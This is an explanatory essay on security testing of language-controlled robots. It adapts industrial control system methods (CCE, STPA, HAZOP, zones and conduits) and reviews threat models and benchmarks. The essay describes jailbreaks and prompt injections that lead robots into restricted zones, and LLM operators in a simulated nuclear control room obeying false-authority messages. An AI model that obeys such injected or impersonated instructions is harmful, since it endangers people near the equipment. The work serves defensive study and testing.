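# Red teaming language-controlled robots: what industrial control system security can teach

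## Language-controlled robots, industrial control systems and security testing

A language-controlled robot uses a language model to choose some or all of its actions in response to written or spoken instructions in ordinary words. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that responds to prompts with text, plans or computer code. Engineers have connected such models to mechanical arms, wheeled platforms and humanoids, so that a person can ask for a clean kitchen without specifying the steps. Anyone who can influence the words the model receives may also be able to influence the robot's movements, and researchers have begun to test for this weakness.

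Industrial engineers faced a similar difficulty much earlier. An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, networks and devices that run a physical process, such as generating electricity or manufacturing goods. Specialists have tested these systems for security weaknesses for over twenty years, knowing that a careless test can move a machine and hurt someone. Whether their practices suit robots depends a good deal on how each kind of system turns a command into motion.

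### From an instruction to a movement

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from request to action into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The LLM breaks a request into ordered steps, using sensor data about the robot's surroundings. A translation module turns the steps into short programs, simple motor commands or calls to the robot's functions. Motors and grippers carry these out, and the sensors send data on the outcome back to the LLM, which can then correct the plan.

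In many designs the LLM does not control the motors directly. *ADM-Planner* (2026) describes one such design for mobile robots with arms. The LLM receives the goal, the robot's position, the object in its gripper, the task rules, a list of available skills and selected records from memory. It can reply only with a sequence of named skills, such as navigating or grasping, each with arguments of a fixed type. Software rejects invalid replies and rechecks each step against the latest memory before passing it to a conventional controller, which plans the path and avoids collisions. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a similar split in robots already on sale, where small models and control algorithms handle the lower-level work.

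*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) reviews several other forms that the layer between instruction and movement can take. SayCan filters the possible skills by an estimate of what the robot can do. LM-Nav converts an instruction into waypoints for a navigation planner, and Code-as-Policies produces program code that calls the robot's functions. Depending on the design, a tester can inspect a list of skills, a route or a program.

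A vision-language-action (VLA) model leaves much less to inspect because it turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes it from a vision-language model, which also processes images and words but does not generate robot actions. According to *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), VLA models learn to generate actions from recordings of physical interaction, whereas an LLM used for planning needs extra components for low-level control.

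Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, describe the whole loop as a chain in which each step produces the next. From the user's task, the stored context and memory, and the raw sensor data, the system forms a structured picture of the world, then internal reasoning, a plan and an executable action. The action changes the robot's state and then its physical surroundings, which the sensors observe again. In an end-to-end VLA model, the picture of the world, the reasoning and the plan may never appear outside the model, in which case testers cannot read the plan and safeguards cannot block it.

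Current products mix the two designs. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a planning model that talks with people, calls user-defined functions and passes motor execution to a lower-level VLA model. Google DeepMind (2026) released such a VLA model, Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid. The lowest layer in this design is also a learned model, whereas *ADM-Planner* uses a conventional controller. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes another system that falls between the two designs. Its experiments used GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, with no extra training on robots. The model chose target positions for a robot's arms, and a fixed converter with no learned parts turned them into motion. The study's definition of a VLA model excludes this system, although the LLM controls the arms almost directly.

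Someone might ask a mobile robot in a warehouse to enter a marked zone that it must keep out of because people work there on foot. In a chain like that of *ADM-Planner*, the LLM might decline the request, the software that checks skills might reject a destination inside the zone, or the navigation controller might have a map that marks the zone as closed. Collision avoidance would not be enough, because an empty zone contains nothing to hit. A VLA model may not produce an explicit destination for software to reject, so a check would have to use the robot's position or the movement it is about to make. It is hard to judge a request from its wording alone, because an order to move forward that is harmless in an open hall would cause a breach at the edge of the zone. Huang and colleagues make the same point with a robot near a cliff.

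### How an industrial control system works

Industrial control systems are a type of operational technology (OT), meaning computing that monitors or changes the physical world, as opposed to office information technology (IT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts with the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure or temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and calculates a response. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, then acts on the process, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

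The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines according to a fixed program. Operators monitor the process and change set points at a display station called the human-machine interface. Their instructions reach the controller as numbers and settings, which leave far less room for interpretation than a sentence does.

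Some plants add a safety instrumented system, a separate controller used only to bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a preset limit. It typically has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and engineers often keep it independent so that a failure in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. Stouffer and colleagues note that the two systems used to be completely separate, but some newer designs let them communicate. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent would be a device that receives no instructions and cuts power to the wheels at the boundary. The collision avoidance in *ADM-Planner* is weaker because it is part of the same controller that steers the robot.

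Office security teams usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data) and then availability (the system works when people need it). Stouffer and colleagues give the order for OT as safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality. Safety comes first because loss of control can kill people. Availability comes next because many processes run continuously, so operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and may not be able to restart a component at will. A leak of information does not directly cause physical damage, but confidentiality still matters because a stolen plant diagram helps the next attacker.

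This ranking shapes the tests. *Cyber Security Assessments of Industrial Control Systems* (2011), a guide from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), draws on the testing experience of Idaho National Laboratory in the United States. It warns that ordinary scanning tools, which send rapid and often invalid requests to every computer on a network, can make control systems malfunction or halt. In an accident that became public in 2005, a scan set a robot arm swinging. CPNI therefore tells testers to develop any exploit on a development or evaluation system and never on an active one.

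### Kinds of test, and what testers know

CPNI describes a vulnerability assessment as a search for weaknesses that ends in a report. The team reviews code and settings, and may report weaknesses without exploiting them. A penetration test is narrower. Testers imitate an attacker to find out whether someone with a given level of access can achieve a particular goal. CPNI cautions that this does not find a high percentage of the weaknesses present. A red team exercise also tests the defenders. The testers hide what they do, most staff get no warning, and the organisation's security team tries to stop the testers.

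An assessment of the warehouse robot might find, from the configuration alone, that only the LLM's refusal keeps the robot out of the zone. A penetration test would try to get the robot into the zone. A red team exercise would try the same thing without telling most of the staff, and that secrecy is hard to justify when some of them are in the zone.

CPNI recommends that the owner's experts assess and repair the system repeatedly, and that an outside team then do the same, before penetration testers or a red team check the result. Assessments of control systems are also unusually open. Nobody hides the testing, and plant staff work beside the testers, partly because Idaho's teams found that staff often already know where the problems are.

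AI researchers instead use "red teaming" to mean searching for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Usually no defending team takes part, so the activity is closer to CPNI's penetration test. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries, lists AI red teaming and offensive security assessments together as one item among the regular checks on AI in industrial plants.

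Research on language-controlled robots often discusses two kinds of input, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user input that makes a model do what its safety training should make it refuse. Huang and colleagues stress that a jailbreak succeeds on a robot only if the output is also a valid command that the machine can execute. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that the model reads or sees, which the model follows as if they came from its user. For a robot, that material includes writing in its surroundings. According to Liu and colleagues, the model reads this text correctly, and the fault is that it gives the text too much authority.

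Tests also differ in how much the testers know at the start. Black-box testers have no inside information, white-box testers have all of it, including network diagrams and source code, and grey-box testers have some of it. CPNI considers grey-box testing generally the best choice for control systems because it combines benefits of the other two. Owners sometimes ask for black-box tests to satisfy a certifier or a regulator, but CPNI objects that a targeted attack nearly always requires some knowledge of the system, and that an insider may know as much as the owner. It is safer to assume that a determined attacker has already gathered the information, and to give the testers what they need. This is a much stronger argument against black-box testing than against white-box testing, and taken strictly it would lead most owners to choose grey-box tests that give the testers most of the inside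 information.

Huang and colleagues apply the same three terms to robots, but use them to describe what an attacker knows rather than what an owner hands over. Their white-box attacker has the LLM's internal weights and the robot's complete set of functions. The black-box attacker can only speak or type to the robot. In the grey-box case, which they regard as highly realistic, the attacker knows which LLM the robot uses and which functions it can call for planning, but has no access to the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters. A tester with grey-box access could learn whether the LLM will order the robot into the forbidden zone, but if the robot then stopped at the line, the tester might be unable to tell what had stopped it. A robot's owner can supply the missing information about the controllers more easily than the weights of an LLM that runs on another company's servers, so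 the owner may be unable to arrange full white-box testing.

### Are robots operational technology?

Some security specialists now propose classifying humanoid robots as operational technology (OT). Underhill (2026), in *OT Security*, advises companies to do so from the start, arguing that tools for protecting office computers are designed for devices that can tolerate scanning, updates and delays, which a machine that moves among people may not. Underhill also notes that someone who influences the planning layer could trigger legitimate robot actions for malicious reasons, with entry into restricted areas as one possible result. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, an institute of the Czech Technical University, independently calls a humanoid an "OT-like asset" and recommends a separate network zone for it. Most of that article, however, concerns sound, video and operating data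 leaking from one humanoid model. The recommended zone is therefore largely meant to protect confidentiality, which OT engineers rank last among their security goals.

Both authorities cite NIST's definition of OT, and it does support them. In it, Stouffer and colleagues describe OT as programmable equipment that interacts with its physical surroundings or manages other devices that do. The equipment detects or causes changes by monitoring or controlling what happens in those surroundings. A robot that drives across a warehouse plainly does this. NIST's examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems but not robots, although the glossary entry for "actuator" mentions a robot control system as one thing that can drive an actuator. Underhill's paraphrase adds a requirement for guarantees of reliability, safety and performance. The definition has no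 such requirement, so it covers a cheap toy robot as well as a refinery.

A robot therefore fits the class easily, but that does little to show that industrial test methods will work on it. Liu and colleagues doubt that even LLM security and traditional robot security combined would cover language-controlled robots. The official guidance may also change. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January and proposed new material on AI and on further types of OT, such as building automation, transit and maritime systems.

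CISA and its partners define an AI-enabled OT system as any OT system with at least one AI component, which would include every language-controlled robot. Their guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, and it places LLMs typically in a company's business networks, well above the controllers. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. A warehouse robot that relies only on its LLM to stay out of the forbidden zone would go against that advice, and no test would be needed to show it.

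## Analysis on paper: starting from the physical harm

Engineers can assess a dangerous machine before sending it any commands, by working out on paper what it must never do and what could make it do that. The machine doesn't move during this analysis, so it can't hurt anyone. Industrial assessors tend to start with a physical harm, such as a death or a wrecked turbine, and work back to the commands that could cause it, whereas IT testers often start with a software flaw and ask what an intruder could gain from it.

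One reason to start from the physical harm is that a plant usually has more flaws than its owner can repair, and many of them could never hurt anyone. Physical damage also doesn't require a flaw. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and the reports on the later phases point out that an attacker can misuse functions the designers included on purpose. A language-controlled robot is an extreme case, because it is built to drive forward and a search for software bugs would never list that function.

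### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) for the owners of critical infrastructure. Its *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) distinguishes CCE from a traditional cybersecurity assessment because the owner receives engineering changes as well as cyber controls. The CCE team assumes from the start that the attacker is already inside the network, has every password, understands the equipment well and has ample resources. The laboratory's premise is that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target.

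In the first of four phases, the team lists events that would cripple the organisation's main function, using accidents, human error and natural disasters as models. The team then removes the events that nobody could cause through computers and scores the rest for severity. Freeman and colleagues give an example scale for an electricity company with six criteria: the area affected, the length of the outage, the breadth of the attack, the owner's confidence in the restored system, safety, and cost. Each criterion gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points and a weight from 1 to 3. The severity score is the weighted total as a percentage of the maximum.

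The worked example for the scale is an accident that involved no attacker. A power interruption at a new plant knocked out the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine lost its lubrication as it ran down. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. With the criteria in the order listed above, the event scores 3×1 + 3×5 + 3×3 + 2×3 + 2×1 + 1×3 = 38 points out of 70, or 54%. The calculation does not include the probability of an attack.

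These weights would be a poor choice for a robot's owner. An event that killed one worker and had no other effect would score only 10 out of 70, or 14%. Raising the weight for safety to 3, the top of the usual range, would increase that only to 20%. Freeman and colleagues tell each organisation to choose its own criteria and weights. For a robot that works near people, it would make more sense to treat any event that could credibly kill someone as high-consequence, whatever its total score.

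In the second phase, the team gathers manuals, diagrams, access lists and supplier details until it knows everything an attacker would need. The resulting file would be very useful to a real attacker, so Freeman and colleagues want a plan for protecting it before the collecting starts. In the third phase, the team takes the attacker's side and sketches plausible ways to cause each event, mainly to find the choke points that many of them share.

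The last phase separates protections from mitigations. A protection makes the event impossible to cause by cyber means, while a mitigation helps the owner detect an attack, respond to it or recover. Freeman and colleagues illustrate a protection with a storage tank whose pump is controlled by a PLC. A separate float switch physically disconnects the pump's power when the tank is too full, so an attacker with complete control of the PLC still cannot make the tank overflow by cyber means alone. The warehouse robot's separate cut-off device would also be a protection.

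### Guide words, zones and conduits

In CCE, the team lists events from experience and imagination. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) gives the team more structure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team applies standard guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to how each part of a process is meant to work. For the storage tank, "more" level means an overflow. The team then writes down causes, effects and existing safeguards.

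A HAZOP adapted to cyber causes keeps this worksheet and adds two questions. Could someone produce the deviation through the control system? Would the same access also let them disable the safeguard? If the only safeguard against an overflow is an alarm that runs in the PLC, an intruder in the PLC can cause the overflow and disable the alarm. The same access wouldn't disable the float switch, because the switch has no connection to the PLC.

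Stefanakos and colleagues use a relative of HAZOP called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which analyses the flow of information through a computer system instead of fluid through a pipe. Its five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. For a robot, "commission" means acting without a valid trigger, and "value" covers a wrong sensor reading or excessive force. SHARD does not cover who caused a deviation, so a team would have to add questions about attackers to it too.

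IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial automation, bases the analysis on the layout of the network. Assessors divide the system into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the communication paths between zones). They give each zone and conduit a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against sophisticated attackers with extensive resources). In the warehouse, the server that runs the planner could form one zone and the robot's motor controller another, with a conduit that carries only calls to the robot's skills.

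That would keep a stranger's laptop from driving the wheels. It would do little to stop a misled LLM, because an order to drive to a forbidden place is still a valid skill call from an authorised sender, which the conduit is meant to carry. The system would also have to check the destination.

### From losses to unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals more directly with valid commands that arrive at the wrong moment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) motivates the method with accidents in which every component worked as specified. In one, the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent and their sensors produced a false signal of the kind engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An analysis that looked only for broken parts would have missed this hazard.

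The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as death, injury or damage. They then list hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. A hazard must describe the whole system, not a component, and must be something the designers can control. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart.

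The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. It shows functions rather than wiring. It can include people, for whom no executable model exists, so it can also include an LLM, another controller whose decisions nobody can calculate in advance. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats the LLM as an unreliable component inside a larger system.

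For each command in the diagram, the analysts look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- A controller fails to give the command when the system needs it.
- A controller gives the command when it leads to a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Every entry must state the context, because whether a command is safe depends on it. Braking, for example, is essential while an aircraft is landing but dangerous during take-off.

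Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a good command might have no effect. The controller may have broken down, its decision rules may be wrong, or bad feedback may have made its model of the world wrong. To cover security, the analysts also ask whether an adversary could have introduced each flaw or false reading, which takes little extra work. For an LLM, however, these explanations tend to lack detail. Engineers can trace a bad braking decision to a rule in the software and correct that rule, but often they can write only that an LLM might give the unsafe command.

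### A threat model of a robot run from the cloud

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, April 2026) presents a threat model that starts from the components instead. It analyses a single ground robot that depends on a nearby computer, the edge server. This server gathers sensor data, writes the prompts and sends them to an LLM that another company runs in the cloud. It then turns the LLM's plan into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link.

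The data flow diagram by Nagaraja and colleagues has five processes and three data stores on the server, and the robot is a sixth process. One trust boundary encloses the server and another encloses the robot. The user, the cloud LLM, an external camera, outside data services and the physical surroundings are outside both. Nagaraja and colleagues use STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), to examine six points where information crosses from one domain to another.

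They sort the threats into three categories: conventional cyber threats such as altered network traffic, adversarial threats such as images that fool the vision software, and conversational threats such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. They give no total, which would mean little because they merge overlapping entries from different catalogues. Their main finding is that threats from different categories arise at the same crossings. The wireless link to the robot, for example, is exposed to all three, so a specialist in only one category would miss some of the threats there.

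Nagaraja and colleagues trace three chains of events up to the robot's movement. One begins with a hostile instruction from a user and ends with the robot heading for an obstacle or into a restricted area, much like the warehouse case. Another begins with misleading material in front of the external camera, which the vision software converts into words that the LLM may treat as an instruction. In the third, the hostile text comes from an outside service that the LLM consults on its own, and the exchange never passes through the edge server.

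All three chains pass through the LLM and then over the wireless link. In CCE's terms, the handover of commands to the robot is a choke point, and a check there would apply regardless of what the LLM had read. Nagaraja and colleagues report that nothing in the design between the user interface and the robot independently judges whether a plan is safe. They describe the robot as sensors, an onboard computer and a controller, with no separate emergency stop. Because they drew the design themselves, their result is a sound warning about robots built this way, but it doesn't show how many real robots are.

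Nagaraja and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker than CCE does. They assume that nobody has privileged access at the start, and they exclude the capabilities of nation-states. A CCE team would assume that the attacker controls the edge server from the start. A check on outgoing commands would then be worthless if it ran on that server, which is a strong argument for putting it on the robot or in a separate device.

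No component in the design keeps tamper-evident logs, so after an accident, investigators could not tell whether a user, the LLM, a sensor or the network had caused the movement. A test team would have the same trouble explaining its own results.

### A hazard analysis of a robot that holds patients

In their mammography study, Stefanakos and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from harm to design, and considered mistakes rather than attacks. MammoBot is a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives to draw the procedure as eight stages, from start-up to the patient's release.

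They applied the SHARD guide words to each step to find technical and procedural deviations, and used STPA only for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. For example, a radiographer might approve a movement without reviewing the safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to rest. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading the system's state, not from broken components.

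The researchers used these findings to tighten all 19 original requirements and add eight new ones. Originally, the robot only had to stop at once when the radiographer or patient asked. Now nothing may bypass a stop request, and the request travels through a high-priority channel that does not depend on the state of the user interface. The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Testers can try to violate specific requirements like these much more easily than an instruction to "be careful".

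Using STPA only for human actions made sense for MammoBot, where SHARD covered the machine. In a language-controlled robot, the LLM's commands are the ones that most need the context STPA requires, so the analysis should include them, as Leveson and Thomas intended.

### The forbidden zone, step by step

For the warehouse robot, the loss is death or injury to a person on foot, and the hazard is that the robot is inside the marked zone. The definition of a hazard assumes the worst case, in which someone is in the zone, so a test that ends with the robot in an empty zone has found a hazard even though it caused no loss. "The LLM obeys a jailbreak" would not qualify as a hazard, because it names a component and describes only one of many possible reasons the robot could enter the zone.

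The first constraint is that the robot must stay out of the zone. The second is that if it gets in, something must detect this and stop it before it reaches anyone. In the control structure, a person's order goes to the LLM, then to the software that checks skills, then to the navigation controller, and finally to the wheels. The robot's position goes back up the chain as feedback. The separate device at the boundary has its own sensor and acts only on the wheels.

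| Unsafe command | Barrier that should stop it | Evidence a test must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM orders a drive to a place inside the zone, or along a route through it | Software outside the LLM compares the destination and the whole route with a map of the zone | The software rejects every forbidden destination and route tried, including those just over the line, and accepts permitted ones |
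| The navigation controller gives no stop command as the robot nears the line | The separate device cuts power to the wheels | The robot stops short of the line with the controller's own stop function switched off |
| The controller gives the stop command too late | The device acts far enough from the line to allow for the full stopping distance | Measured stopping positions at top speed, with the heaviest load, on the actual floor |
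| A drive command lasts too long, or a stop command ends too soon | Every drive command expires, and only a person on site can restart the robot after a stop | The robot halts when its commands expire and stays halted after a stop until someone restarts it |

The stopping distance is easy to underestimate. A robot that moves at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, that is about 1.4 metres. If a device acts only when this robot reaches the line, the robot can stop that far inside the zone.

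The barriers don't include the LLM's refusal because the analysis assumes the LLM has already given the unsafe command. With a VLA model, the top row may also lose its barrier, which would make the device at the boundary even more important.

The loss scenarios would include an outdated map, a wrong estimate of the robot's position, an ambiguous order and an LLM that someone has deliberately misled. The device should stop the robot in all of these cases if its own sensor is correct. Testers can therefore learn a lot about the device without a jailbreak, by using the ordinary controls to order the robot towards the line. They would still need adversarial prompts to find out how often the LLM gives such orders. Both kinds of test could begin in a simulator that records the robot's position.

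### Likelihood, barriers and missing hazards

None of these tables contains a probability. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and do not ask which outcome is more likely. Older techniques multiply the failure rates of components, which assumes that failures are random, and Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail that way. The assumption fits an attacker even less, because an attacker can choose the moment. For the last phase of CCE, Freeman and colleagues do suggest using likelihood to decide what to fix first, based on known threats and the difficulty of each attack. This gives the owner a rough order of priority, but no estimate of how often someone will send the warehouse robot into the zone.

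The entries for barriers describe intentions, and only a test of the finished barrier can show whether it works. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. Freeman and colleagues likewise say that the value of a protection depends on how the owner implements it. A float switch that has rusted in place, for example, gives no protection. Stefanakos and colleagues describe their requirements as inputs to later verification, not guarantees of safety, and note that differences between the design and the finished system can greatly reduce the value of a SHARD study.

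Hazards that nobody thought of are harder to deal with. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but the types cover only the ways a command already in the diagram can go wrong. If the analysts forget that a maintenance tablet can also drive the robot, they will write no entries for the tablet. The handbook describes an interaction that is easy to miss. A rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them, and they blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived.

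Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. That is a good reason to prefer STPA, although the comparisons cannot show how many scenarios none of the methods found. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal way to construct the scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic about foresight. They argue that "unintended" often means only that nobody looked, and they used an LLM to help look more widely. For a simple application that recommends walking trails, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Their approach could reduce the expert labour that makes STPA expensive. But even 50 hazards is several times what Leveson and Thomas consider manageable, and people still have to judge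 which matter.

The warehouse example is also incomplete, because it lists no loss from a robot that stops. A robot that loses power at the edge of the zone could block an emergency exit.

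## Simulated plants and robots

A simulator is a program that calculates how a plant or a robot would respond to commands. Testers can use one to overheat a reactor or drive a robot into a crowd without hurting anyone, and then start again. They can also run thousands of trials, or repeat a trial with only one thing changed, which is very hard to do with hardware.

*Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) points out that a large physical test bed for industrial systems needs money, specialist staff and official permission for potentially unsafe experiments, and that a successful attack may break it. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) adds that copying a physical test bed takes so long that it is often impractical. Other researchers can copy a simulator in minutes and check the result.

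### The Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process, one of the most widely used simulated plants, began as a challenge for control engineers. In 1993, Downs and Vogel published this model of a chemical plant with code for its sensors, actuators and disturbances, but left out the control strategy and invited others to supply one. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. Krotofil and colleagues count 50 variables that describe its condition, along with 41 measurements and 12 quantities that a controller can adjust.

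Candell, Zimmerman and Stouffer (2015), in *An Industrial Control System Cybersecurity Performance Testbed*, considered the process suitable for security research partly because it is unstable without control, so interfering with the controller has physical consequences. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) used the model to attack every relevant sensor and measure the effect on production, which took more attacks than anyone would allow on a working plant.

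Krotofil and colleagues built the process into an open-source framework, the Damn Vulnerable Chemical Process, in which a user can falsify sensor readings or commands to actuators. The original model produced identical results on every run, which made it easy to compare two defences but impossible to see how much an outcome depended on luck. The framework therefore draws new random numbers for each run, though the user can reuse the same numbers or switch them off. Tests of LLMs need both varied and repeatable runs, because an LLM may respond differently each time it receives the same message.

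The model does not specify the plant's chemicals or equipment. It can show the reactor pressure exceeding a limit, but not what would then happen to a particular vessel. The framework also includes a model of a vinyl acetate plant, which specifies real chemicals and uses 246 variables to describe the plant's state.

Researchers still use the Tennessee Eastman process. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of it to a virtual control network and searched for chains of attacks and faults. They found a path to one critical failure only when they included the plant's own safety responses in the analysis, because a response such as opening a diagnostic connection can expose equipment to a further attack. This is a good reason to test the warehouse robot's restart after an emergency stop as carefully as the stop itself.

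### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the operators of a simulated nuclear power plant with LLMs. The plant has no robots, but an attacker can cause physical harm in the same way, by sending messages in ordinary language to an LLM that controls equipment.

Five copies of the same LLM run the control room. One is the senior operator and has final command, two run the reactor and turbine sides, one is a field operator who can take only minor actions, and one is a safety adviser who reviews decisions. A fixed rule grades every action by its type, the equipment involved and the state of the plant. Minor actions take effect at once, while major ones need approval from a mock console, which stands in for a human and follows set rules.

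The attacker has four message channels, which represent an outsider, someone posing as a colleague, a compromised supplier and a compromised auxiliary AI agent. A session lasts up to ten turns, and after each turn the attacker receives a summary of what the message caused.

At every time step, the simulator recalculates the state of six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, the heat sink, the integrity of the coolant system, the integrity of the containment and control of radioactivity. Each is intact, degraded or lost, and the run ends as soon as one is lost. Only a loss counts towards the attack success rate, which is the share of sessions in which the attack succeeds.

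Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four fairly small models. They also generated new attacks against two of these models.

| Model | Replayed sessions that ended in a loss | Sessions that defeated only this model | Success rate of fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | not tested |
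| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | not tested |

Fifty of the replayed sessions, about a third, defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. The counts imply that 37 sessions defeated one model, 11 defeated two and 2 defeated three. Lee and colleagues call the models' weaknesses nearly disjoint. They calculate that a panel of all four models, each with a veto, would have blocked all 50 attacks, although they treat this as an upper bound.

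The models' failures look unrelated, which is a weaker result than each model being strong where the others are weak, so "disjoint" is too strong a word. If each model failed at its own rate and independently of the others, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and probably no session would defeat all four. The actual numbers are close to that. Each model also ran with a single random seed, so some of the failures may be chance and not recur in a second run. Some differences between the models do look real. For example, Gemma failed in 7 of the 18 sessions aimed at suppressing a pressure alarm, while GPT-5.4 mini failed in only one.

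The replay figures are not a worst case either, because a live attacker can drop an approach that is failing and press one that is working, while a recorded attacker sends the same messages however the operators respond. Fresh attacks succeeded about twice as often as replayed ones against GPT-5.4 mini and more than four times as often against Claude Haiku 4.5, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Part of the gap may come from how the replayed sessions were filtered. Lee and colleagues also warn that they generated some of the recordings against one particular model, so the set may favour attacks on that model's weaknesses. Replay is a fair way to compare models on the same messages, but it is weak evidence of how well any of them would withstand a determined attacker, who could replay the recordings and then try something else.

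### Why a defence can help one model and not another

Lee and colleagues also tested ten optional guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block or change an action. With all ten on, the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% for GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the guardrails work only when the operators state their intentions in a form software can classify, such as an action request or a citation of a procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the software missed.

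The safety adviser produced a larger difference. In normal plant operation with every guardrail on, adding the adviser cut the success rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser was a copy of the model it supervised, and in the logs the Claude adviser approved many requests from people with false authority that the GPT adviser vetoed.

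There is strong evidence that the adviser helped GPT-5.4 mini but weak evidence that it harmed Claude Haiku 4.5, because each setting had only 72 sessions and chance alone could easily produce a rise of ten points. The safer conclusion is that the same defence affected the two models very differently, so an owner who replaces the LLM has to test the defences again. In the warehouse, this applies most to a second LLM that reviews the first one's plans. A program that compares a destination with a map will return the same result whichever LLM chose the destination, as long as every movement has to pass through that program.

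### Simulated robot arms

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLA models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The robot receives an ordinary request to move something, with no attempt to deceive it, and the danger comes from a hazardous or fragile object in the scene. The software detects harm from the simulated physical state. Harm can be a single event such as a collision, an event repeated too many times, or two events in a dangerous order.

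The average attack success rate ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each scene for up to ten rounds to bring out the harm, so these figures don't measure how often accidents would happen. They are closer to a worst case than the results of Lee and colleagues' replays. When Zhang and colleagues reused finished scenes on the same models they had adjusted them for, only 45.9% to 70.5% of single trials caused harm.

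The more capable models generally caused more harm. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.1% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, and its attack success rate was 90.5%, compared with 64.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to run into the hazard. The results for harms that need two events in order fit this explanation. OpenVLA caused them in at most 28% of trials in any group of scenes, while each of the other five models caused them in at least 70%. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the robot isn't skilled enough to cause the harm, so testers should also report how well it does its ordinary work.

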